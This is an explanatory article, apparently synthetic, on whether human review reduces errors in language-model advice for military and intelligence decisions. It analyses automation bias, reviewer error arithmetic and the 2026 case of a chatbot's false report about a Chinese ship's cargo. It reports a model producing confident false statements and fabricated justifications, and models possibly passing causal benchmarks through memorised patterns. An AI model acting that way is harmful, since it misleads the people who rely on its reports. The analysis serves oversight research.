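# Human oversight of language-model advice in military and security decisions

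## What it means for human review to reduce errors

Human oversight of language-model advice means that a person checks what an AI system has written before a military or intelligence organisation acts on it. Language models, such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in fluent prose. Armed forces and intelligence services now use them to analyse intelligence, draft plans and help select targets, and their rules rely on a person who reads the output and can reject it.

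Whether a human reviewer makes the final decision more accurate is an empirical question. To judge a particular case, we need to know what the model or other aid got wrong, who reviewed it (with what information and how much time), how often the reviewer caught the errors, and what would have happened under another arrangement. That comparison matters because a reviewer can catch most of an aid's mistakes and still leave the organisation worse off than if nobody had reviewed its output.

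### Decision-support systems and their military uses

Language models that advise on military decisions are one kind of decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends a judgement or action to a person, who may accept or reject it. Medicine and aviation have used such systems for years. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, surveyed the military versions, most of them American. Some map friendly and enemy forces, pick out odd ship movements or financial transactions, or summarise news coverage. Others plan resupply, choose artillery targets and match weapons to them, or generate "courses of action", the military term for alternative plans. More ambitious systems are said to forecast uprisings, crises or a plan's chance of success. Language models are a recent addition, mainly for evaluating intelligence and generating courses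 of action. Scale AI, an American company, markets a chatbot called Donovan that a customer can adapt to classified data.

The best-known American system, the Maven Smart System, grew out of techniques other than language models. It combines computer vision, other machine learning and data integration to help identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. This efficiency also leaves far fewer people to notice errors. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. Language models also had a part in that war. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*,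 a syndicated Bloomberg report from June 2026, says that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provides tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran.

The kind of aid matters for review because different aids fail in different ways. A radar classifier labels a track, and an operator can check the label against the track's speed and height. A language model supplies both a label and reasons for it. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models produce confident false statements and made-up justifications, which tend to fit what the user expects instead of showing how the model reached its answer. Research they cite found that such explanations make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. So the reasons a reviewer would naturally use to check the advice may be part of the error.

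Someone qualified to review one tool's output may not be qualified to review another's. Probasco and colleagues describe a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. They argue that it would be irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander, who outranks the officer but lacks the background to spot a missed indicator or an invented fact.

### What the rules ask for

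Having a human in the loop means that a person must approve an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The term does not specify how well the person must review the output. An officer can meet the requirement by spending an hour with the underlying reports or by glancing at a screen and clicking to approve.

Official usage varies too. The Pentagon revised US targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. As NDTV describes it, the doctrine uses "human in the loop" only for systems in which a human initiates actions. It treats that as current practice and anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. It also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but the scope of that assurance depends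 on which decisions count as critical.

The main US policy on autonomous weapons uses a different formula. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. (The department has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.) The directive is fairly specific about how to get there:

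- Systems must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily and see the system's status.
- The military services must certify that operators have had training in what the system can do.
- Senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding.

The directive does not define what counts as an "appropriate" level. The Arms Control Association pointed out this omission when the 2023 version repeated it from the earlier one.

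The directive's scope is the larger difficulty for language models, because it covers only weapon systems. A chatbot that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan therefore falls outside it, even if the summary leads to a strike. The boundary is blurry, because the directive does cover functions such as cueing and prioritising targets for an operator when they are part of a semi-autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive does not cover the use and specific testing of AI. That is an overstatement, since the directive requires rigorous tests of AI inside weapons, but it is a fair description for AI elsewhere. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*,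 issued in June 2026, ordered an update of the 2023 directive within 90 days and a review every year.

The international counterpart, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, applies to military AI in general, not only weapons, but has less force. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by October 2024, and the Lieber Institute's commentary describes its contents as non-legally binding guidelines. In AGORA's copy of the *Political Declaration* (2023), endorsing states agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test systems throughout their life, and to train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias".

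Neither document measures whether review works. The directive comes closest by requiring officials to verify, before fielding, a demonstration that the interface and the training allow operators to exercise appropriate judgment. But it does not specify what share of errors an operator should catch, or how often an operator may overrule a system that was right. Programme offices may not have these figures either. The Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, surveyed officials responsible for ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, without records from the field, nobody can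 work out how often reviewers there are right.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Over-reliance means accepting advice more often than its accuracy warrants. Much of the research concerns one source of over-reliance, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated aid in place of one's own checking. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from an aid, as when an analyst forwards a false alert. An error of omission is missing something because the aid did not flag it, as when the software leaves a convoy unmarked and the analyst never looks at that stretch of road. A rule that a human must approve every output mainly addresses errors of commission, because when the software flags nothing, there is no output to approve.

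The standard example of operators accepting wrong advice is Patriot, an American air-defence system that classifies radar tracks and contained no language model. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing the pilot. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The system had also misclassified the F/A-18 as a missile.

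The opposite failure occurred on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and involved no language model. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement. The US Navy's investigators were more cautious about what the system had concluded. They found that the recorded data were accurate and showed a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while members of the crew reported a descending fighter. The crew had roughly seven minutes from the airliner's take-off to decide, and were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. On either account, the ship's equipment held the correct reading and the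 people interpreting it made the error.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of the harm caused by algorithm aversion, which is rejecting advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is right. The term may not fit this case, since a frightened crew can misread a correct display without any prejudice against machines. The crew's motive made no difference to the people on the airliner, and errors can be counted without establishing why they were made.

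Reviewers should aim for calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Telling them to be more sceptical does not produce this. Equal scepticism towards good and bad advice would have helped the Tornado's crew but would also have led to more cases like the Vincennes.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that an aid advises on a choice between two options and that its advice is wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer accepts wrong advice with probability *f* and rejects right advice with probability *r*. The probability that the final decision is wrong is then

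*pf* + (1 − *p*)*r*

The first term is bad advice that gets through. The second is good advice thrown away. If the organisation simply accepted everything, its error would be *p*, so that is the number review has to beat. (Errors of omission fit in as well, provided that one treats the aid's silence as advice that nothing is there.)

As a hypothetical example, suppose *f* = 0.40 and *r* = 0.05, so the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong advice and overrules 5% of the right advice. If an aid makes 1,000 recommendations and 10% are wrong, the reviewer accepts 40 of the 100 wrong ones and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. The total is 85 errors, or 8.5%, compared with 10% under automatic acceptance, so review helps a little.

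If the same reviewer uses a better aid, one that is wrong only 2% of the time, then 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and 980 are right. The reviewer accepts 8 of the wrong ones and rejects 49 of the right ones, which makes 57 errors, or 5.7%, compared with 2% without review. The reviewer still catches 60% of the aid's mistakes, but review nearly triples the number of wrong decisions because there are so many more right recommendations to reject by mistake. Review reduces errors only when *p*(1 − *f*) is larger than (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is the aid's error rate, *f* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer accepts, and *r* is the share of right ones the reviewer rejects. For this reviewer, the aid must be wrong more than about 7.7% of the time for review to reduce errors.

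Some aids are reliable enough that human correction adds errors. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can and manual correction makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots try to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Kahn argues more broadly that putting a human in front of a machine does not by itself reduce risk, and the arithmetic supports this. But a catapult launch, unlike an intelligence assessment, is a narrow task governed by physics, which engineers can test repeatedly. Probasco and colleagues point out that human behaviour follows no physical law, that data on war are scarce, and that users are likely to apply a chatbot to tasks for which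 nobody has validated it. For much of what a language model does in a headquarters, *p* is unknown, so the catapult example does not justify removing human review there.

A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad may still accept 90% of it. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time (*p* = 0.10), this reviewer accepts wrong advice in 9% of cases and rejects right advice in another 9%. The total error rate is 18%, nearly double the aid's own. Whenever an aid is right more than half the time, rejecting its advice at random adds errors. Review reduces errors only if the reviewer can tell good advice from bad, which requires something the aid did not supply, such as independent information, relevant expertise, or the time to use either.

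*f* and *r* also change when the aid changes. Kahn and colleagues, whose own experiment concerns West Point cadets, cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an upgrade cuts *p* from 0.10 to 0.05 but the reviewer becomes less careful, so that *f* rises from 0.40 to 0.80. The reviewer's added trust then offsets the software's improvement, so wrong advice still gets through in 4% of all cases, and total error rises slightly, from 8.5% to 8.75%.

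The calculations so far treat all errors as equally harmful, which is often unreasonable. Wrongly rejecting a recommendation may cause an hour's delay, while wrongly accepting one may kill people. If a wrong acceptance is ten times as harmful as a wrong rejection, the expected harm per decision for the earlier aid that is wrong 2% of the time is 10 × 0.008 + 0.049 = 0.129 with review, in units of one wrong rejection. With automatic acceptance it is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20. Review therefore reduces expected harm, even though it produces almost three times as many errors. At these error rates, the two approaches are equally harmful when a wrong acceptance is about four times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

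This is probably the best argument for keeping a person in the loop with very accurate systems, but it depends on which error does more harm. On the Vincennes, the lethal mistake was rejecting right advice. If that error is ten times as harmful as accepting wrong advice, then even with the poorer aid, which is wrong 10% of the time, the expected harm is 0.04 + 10 × 0.045 = 0.49 with review and 0.10 with automatic acceptance. For an air-defence crew, the more harmful error may change within the same hour, depending on whether the screen shows a missile or an airliner.

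Human review can be compared with automatic acceptance or with a person working without the aid, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. If an analyst alone would be wrong 7% of the time (another invented figure), the reviewed aid at 8.5% makes fewer errors than automatic acceptance but more than the analyst. If the analyst alone would be wrong 15% of the time, the reviewed aid at 5.7% makes far fewer errors than the analyst, but more than automatic acceptance would. An experiment that reports only one of these comparisons leaves out half of what a commander needs to know. The unaided alternative can also be hard to define in practice. Software may go through more material than any staff could read, and the errors of the unaided staff would then have to include whatever they missed by leaving material unread.

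The formula *pf* + (1 − *p*)*r* also assumes that there are only two options, so a reviewer who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. When there are more options, the formula understates the errors that remain, because a reviewer who rejects one bad plan out of five may well pick another bad one.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

All this assumes that someone can eventually establish whether the advice was right. With a radar track, it is usually possible to establish whether the aircraft was an airliner. Advice about what to do is harder to score because it rests on claims about cause and effect. Claims about associations, interventions and counterfactuals need to be distinguished. An association is an observed tendency for two things to occur together or to occur apart. An intervention is deliberately setting a factor, rather than observing the value it happens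 to have. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

An invented example shows how far apart these can lie. A region has 200 districts, 100 of them dangerous and 100 quiet. Commanders send patrols mostly where they expect trouble, to 80 of the dangerous districts and 20 of the quiet ones. Over some period the record looks like this:

| Districts | With patrols | Attacked | Without patrols | Attacked |
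|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Quiet | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Patrolled districts have a lower attack rate than unpatrolled ones among both dangerous districts (40% against 50%) and quiet districts (5% against 10%). In the bottom row, which combines them, the association is reversed, with a rate of 33% in patrolled districts and 18% in unpatrolled ones. A hasty reader would conclude from that row that patrols provoke attacks and should stop. The totals are misleading because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. Here the confounder is how dangerous the district was to begin with, which increases both patrols and attacks.

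To find the effect of an intervention, we ask what would happen if the commander ordered patrols regardless of danger. With patrols everywhere, the 100 dangerous districts would see 40 attacks and the 100 quiet ones 5, which is 45 in 200, or 22.5%. With patrols nowhere, they would see 50 and 10, or 30%. Patrolling therefore lowers the rate by 7.5 percentage points, even though in the raw comparison patrolled districts had a rate 15 points higher. Both calculations use the same attack rates for patrolled districts, 40% and 5%, but the raw figure weights them by where patrols happened to go (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%), and the interventional one weights them by how many districts of each kind exist (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%). The second calculation assumes that within each kind of district nothing else affects both patrols and attacks. That assumption would fail if commanders also sent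 patrols wherever an informer had warned of an attack.

Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose a dangerous district had no patrol and suffered an attack. An inquiry into who was to blame would need the probability that a patrol would have prevented the attack, which the table alone does not determine. If patrols never provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the probability is 20%, because patrols would prevent 10 of every 50 such attacks. If patrols prevent some attacks and provoke others, the same rates are compatible with any probability from 20% to 100%.

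A reviewer receives a well-written report from a language model, which says that patrolled districts suffer nearly twice as many attacks and recommends pulling the patrols back. The reviewer can check the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it was produced. That check would matter a great deal if the fact were invented, as in a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. It reveals no error in this case because the 33% and 18% figures are both correct. The mistake is in the step from the figures to the recommendation. To catch it, the reviewer has to ask why the patrols were in those districts and then get the breakdown by type of district.

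A model could spare the reviewer some of this work through causal caution, which is declining to name a cause when the evidence shows only a correlation. This is the right response if the model has only the bottom row of the table. But if it has the full table and a good account of how commanders assigned the patrols, the evidence favours patrolling, and the model would be wrong to withhold that advice.

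## A chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false. An analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, and officials discovered the error only when military aircraft were already in the air. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

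The tool was a language model, unlike the radar systems in the Patriot and Vincennes cases. The central fact in its report was wrong, so a reviewer who checked the sources had a fair chance of catching the mistake. In the patrol example, by contrast, the figures were right but the recommendation did not follow from them.

The public account of the incident comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Many other outlets carried the story, but they mostly repeated CNN's report, so their coverage does not independently confirm it.

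### Who could have checked

The incident began with intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*, a close retelling of CNN's account, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) and gave the wrong answer about the cargo.

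Of the reviewers, the analyst was best placed to see the problem, having the question, the chatbot's answer and at least some of the underlying reporting. Nobody has said publicly whether the analyst compared them. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced a wrong interpretation. It is also not known how much time the analyst had. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some intelligence officials told CNN that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, and that several sources said younger analysts in particular trust the tools with too little scrutiny. Neither remark was about this analyst, whose age and experience are not public.

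How hard the check would have been depends on the kind of error. If the chatbot made up an item, comparing its answer with the manifest would have been enough. If the manifest listed a real item and the chatbot got its purpose wrong, the analyst might have needed an expert in nuclear equipment. Cargo often has several possible uses. Morgan (2026), in *Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns*, describes suspected shipments of sodium perchlorate, which manufacturers use in fireworks and signal flares and which Iran turns into missile propellant. The chemical's name on a manifest would not settle which use the buyer had in mind. (No source connects that chemical to this ship.)

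The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. A supervisor or a second analyst could have stopped the report by asking to see the chatbot session and the manifest. It is unknown whether anyone had that job. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, and that there is no single set of standards for verifying the output.

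The report circulated across the military and reached the people who planned the interception. They could have asked what its conclusion was based on. If anyone did, the preparations continued anyway. The claim would have seemed plausible, since the United States was at war over Iran's nuclear ambitions and was watching cargo from China. In April, the US Navy seized the *Touska*, an Iranian-flagged ship that was carrying Chinese chemicals for making ballistic missiles, according to Pulse Nigeria's *US says seized Iranian ship was carrying Chinese chemicals* (2026). Nobody has linked the two ships, and either episode may have come first. But anyone who checked only whether the report was plausible in the context of that war would probably have accepted it.

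The officials overseeing the operation were the last people who could check the report. Two of CNN's sources described armed personnel preparing to board, and others confirmed that aircraft were flying, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026). Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The operation then stopped.

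### How the standard format hid the report's basis

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that this second use put the finding into the format of an official intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Their trust is reasonable as long as an analyst has to read the sources and judge how far to believe them before producing such a report. But a language model can put any text into that format, even if no one has assessed the sources.

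The claim's origin became harder to see at each stage. The chatbot's answer combined the manifest, the other sources and whatever the model had added into a single statement, so a reader could not tell which of them supported it. The second pass then turned that answer into the prose of a finished report. The report went to people who had never seen the chat, and many of them may not have had access to the intercepts either, because agencies restrict who can read raw signals intelligence. This account is partly inference, because nobody has published the report or its source notes. But officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked closely, which suggests that the report did not make it obvious.

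Mixing the sources may also have made the claim look stronger than it was. A reader who sees that a report draws on both public records and secret intercepts may assume that each confirms the other. Here the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so neither kind of source could have confirmed the claim.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be a fair description of the analyst, although confirming it would require evidence that the analyst skipped checks because the chatbot had answered. It fits the later readers less well. If they did not know that a chatbot was involved, they were relying on a colleague's work and would have had no reason to apply a warning about AI to this document. An obvious remedy is to let readers trace each claim to its source, though experiments are needed to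 test whether this helps them catch more errors.

Trusting a colleague's report without knowing its basis was a problem before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming initiative at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers, who do not brief colleagues on the uncertainty behind their data and may not even ask where the data came from. She thinks AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and much harder to see the origin of the data.

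Schneider's point makes it harder to blame the chatbot alone, because an officer who never questioned sources could have misread the manifest unaided and sent out an equally confident report. It also means any claim that language models have made intelligence worse should be judged against the work of analysts without them, including poor analysts. Schneider's professional judgement is that AI aggravates the problem, but nobody has measured this in real intelligence reports. The effect is plausible, though, because a colleague who questions an officer about a weak report may hear hesitation in the answer, while a chatbot asked to justify itself may produce more fluent text, including the made-up justifications that Probasco and colleagues warn about.

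### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the internal tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The analyst may have used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says this is unclear. The military also has agreements with several AI companies. Without the tool's name, outsiders cannot test it on similar questions or learn whether it showed the analyst its sources.

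Accounts also differ on how the secret material got into the chatbot. Most say that the chatbot combined the sources, but The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed it the mixture of sources. An analyst who supplied everything could have checked the answer against all of it, but if the chatbot searched government databases by itself, its answer may have drawn on intercepts that the analyst had never read.

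The ship's name, its real cargo and the exact date are also unknown. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false", but without knowing what was on board, outsiders cannot judge whether the chatbot confused two similar pieces of equipment or produced something unrelated to the manifest.

The largest gap in the reporting is how the error was discovered. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", and Perfil says that officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. Either could be true, but other retellings of CNN's story include neither detail, and Keating writes that it is unknown how officials discovered the error.

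The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later told the Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and "remains committed to the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". That statement neither confirms nor denies the incident. One of CNN's sources said the military was using AI more and more to choose targets, with "no real guidance" on what a human reviewer should do to keep strikes from killing civilians or friendly troops.

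Within two days of the story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the case. In their letter, described in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they also cite the strike on Minab in Iran and ask whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed. The senators relied on public reports and wrote of "potential" AI hallucination, so their letter adds no new evidence. They set the standard that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", which analysts could be sure of meeting only by withholding all AI-assisted reports, including the correct ones.

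The Government Accountability Office's October review of Pentagon AI projects did not examine the incident, but it shows that few people were responsible for spreading good practice. The division that helps manage education on the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, KJZZ reported. The guidelines are a 2021 memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction.

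### Whether review worked

The argument that human oversight worked rests on the outcome. The chatbot could not order an operation, and people found its mistake before anyone boarded the ship. Organisations have several layers of review because they expect the early ones to miss things. If the chatbot's answer had been accepted automatically, the boarding would have gone ahead, so human review prevented a serious error.

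The case against human oversight rests on what happened before the successful check. The analyst sent the report out, its recipients passed it on or acted on it, and planners built an armed operation around it. The check came when little time was left. One source said the report "almost started a war", although Perfil points out that the public evidence cannot establish whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

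To decide between these readings, we would need to know what prompted the closer look. If officials always re-examine the underlying intelligence before a boarding, similar errors would normally face the same check, and its lateness would matter less. If somebody happened to ask a good question that day, the next false report might not be caught. The public evidence better supports the less favourable reading, because the sequence of events makes the earlier failures clear and nobody has shown that the last check was routine.

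The episode also shows why adding reviewers may achieve little. The hypothetical reviewer accepts 40% of wrong advice. If three such reviewers each examine the sources and judge independently, and any of them can block a report, 6.4% of false reports (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) get past all three. If the second and third see only a polished conclusion and accept it, 40% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

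However, the three independent reviewers would together also block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%, of the true reports. If 10% of all reports are false, total errors rise from 8.5% with one reviewer to about 13.5% with three. The extra reviewers are worth having only if acting on a false report does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as discarding a true one. It plausibly does when the action is boarding a Chinese ship in wartime. But some reports of dangerous cargo are true, as the *Touska* shows, and discarding those also does harm.

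### Why one near miss gives no error rate

The ship incident is not enough to calculate an error rate, because the total number of errors and the number of cases in which one could have occurred are both unknown. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number. TechRadar reports that, according to the Pentagon, more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and generated tens of millions of prompts within five months. That prompt count cannot serve as the number of cases, because most prompts do not become intelligence reports and the analyst may have used a different tool.

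The share of errors that reviewers catch is just as uncertain, because very different shares could each produce exactly one news story. If 20 of 1,000 AI-assisted reports were false, analysts might catch 19 at their desks and officials might catch the last one before an operation, so review would catch all 20. Alternatively, officials might catch one while the other 19 circulate unnoticed, so review would catch 5%.

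Another reason news coverage is a poor sample is that errors analysts correct at their desks rarely become public. Many errors that nobody finds also stay out of the news, especially when a chatbot wrongly clears a ship. No operation would follow such an error of omission, so officials would have no reason to check the report one last time.

With the access the senators requested, inspectors general could draw a random sample of reports, some written with language models and some without, including reports that found nothing suspicious. Specialists could check each report against its original sources. The inspectors could then use drafts and message logs to find out which errors a reviewer had caught, and at what stage.

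## Tests of whether language models can find causes

Checking sources can expose a false fact, such as the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship, but not a wrong conclusion about causes, as in the patrol example. How often reviewers face such conclusions depends on how well language models identify causes. Researchers study this with benchmarks, sets of test problems with known answers. In the benchmarks described here, no person reviews the models' answers, so the scores are evidence about *p*, the share of advice that is wrong, but not about how much of the wrong advice a reviewer would catch.

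### The "causal parrots" dispute

In 2023 Zečević and colleagues proposed that language models might be "causal parrots". A model trained on thousands of statements that smoking causes cancer can repeat the claim, even if it could not work out the effect of smoking from data. Jin and colleagues released CLadder the same year to test causal reasoning separately from memorized knowledge. Its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions supply a causal structure and the relevant probabilities, and some use nonsense words in place of familiar ones. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, or 70% when instructed to work through formal steps. Guessing would give about 50%. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributed most of the models' apparent skill to causal knowledge in their training text.

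Newer models do much better, mainly because of reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer. Vamosi (2025), in *CRAwDAD*, cites a test on 100 CLadder questions in which OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 90%. On the full set, two smaller reasoning models scored 78% and 84% alone, and 87% and 89% after debating each other's answers. One debate concerned students at elite institutions, among whom talent and hard work had a correlation of −0.66. One model concluded that talent affects effort. The other replied that both qualities help people get in, so admitted students who lack one tend to have the other, and the first model corrected itself. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), more capable models are also less likely to answer a question about an intervention with a mere association. On this evidence, the best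 models no longer fit the parrot description, though those of 2023 may have.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that high scores on CLadder show causal reasoning. They generated new CLadder questions, on which current reasoning models regularly scored above 90%. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that they trained on surface features of the questions, reached 87%. A model can answer many questions about the effect of a treatment by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. When the researchers deleted background information and the causal structure, which a formal solution requires, five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points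 above chance. CLadder questions have been widely available online since 2023, so the models may well have learned the patterns in training.

These experiments discredit CLadder as evidence of causal reasoning, but they do not show that the models lack it. A model with no information about a confounder may reasonably just compare the two probabilities, and it may fall back on background information that smoking is harmful if the question gives no probabilities. Clarke and colleagues also found that frontier models scored no better than chance (49% to 52%) on *CounterBench* (2025), a separate set of counterfactual questions with abstract names. But their simple classifier scored 79% on it, so CounterBench also seems to have surface patterns, and it is unclear why the language models did so badly.

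Another limit of CLadder for intelligence work is that every question includes all the information needed to answer it, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out. The model therefore never has to judge whether the evidence supports a causal conclusion.

### How ACED works

A benchmark is harder to pass by recognising patterns if the model has to collect the evidence itself. *ACED*, by Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, presents a benchmark built on this principle and released in October 2026. Some of the funding came from the US Army Research Office and from IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies.

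The main task, ACED-REPAIR, consists of simulated production systems, or "worlds", such as a greenhouse, a data centre or a hospital ward. In each world, output has dropped and the language model has to find out why. A causal model, a set of equations hidden from the language model, determines what happens after any action. The researchers know the equations, so they can calculate the effect of every possible fix, including those nobody tried.

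The language model starts with a situation report that lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the cause of the problem. Others relieve the symptoms, do harm or do nothing. The model has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or write code to analyse the results. At each turn it sees only the situation report, the latest result and its own notes, so a model that takes poor notes loses track of what it has learned.

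At the end, the model recommends a fix and explains the cause. The researchers score the fix by the share of the possible improvement that it recovers:

benefit = (*U*(fix) − *U*(nothing)) / (*U*(best fix) − *U*(nothing))

Here *U* is the expected value of what the system is supposed to achieve. The model never observes the real outcome directly, only a reported outcome that usually tracks it. Doing nothing or making things worse scores 0, and a fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. To pass a separate check on its explanation, the model must name a signal that marks the hidden cause, identify the signals that merely correlate with output, and give the direction of each lever's effect. Chen and colleagues count a world as solved only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

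### A greenhouse in which correlations mislead

In the world that Chen and colleagues describe in most detail, a greenhouse's yield has fallen to about 690 grams per square metre per week. The irrigation runs about 12 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The low setting causes a hidden shortage of micronutrients, which damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture both correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the growers planted each batch, so a model that acted on those correlations would not improve the yield. Three other treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause.

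Setting the irrigation to 25.6 raises a typical unit's yield by 350, to about 1,040, so a fix has to raise it by about 315, to roughly 1,005. A model that finds the right control can still fail if it chooses a poor setting.

In this greenhouse, the correlations suggest the wrong causes. In another type of world, they make a cause appear to have the opposite of its real effect, as they did for the patrols. For example, if growers give a rich feed mostly to sick beds, the beds on that feed may yield less on average even though the feed helps every bed. In ACED, the model can discover the feed's real effect by experiment, putting one fresh batch on the rich feed and another on ordinary feed. The batch on the rich feed yields more.

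### Where the repairs failed

GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) solved less than 4%. The first three figures are averages over three runs on the same 54 worlds. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 43%, 22% and 31% in its individual runs, so small differences between models mean little.

The models did better at finding fixes than at explaining them. If we ignore the explanations, GPT-6 Astra repaired 53% of worlds. A short script repaired about 51% by ranking the controls by their correlation with output and testing the top few, though it had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. Correlation was therefore useful for choosing which controls to test, but a poor substitute for testing them.

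Success depended heavily on the type of problem. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which each model's fix worked, whether or not its explanation was right.

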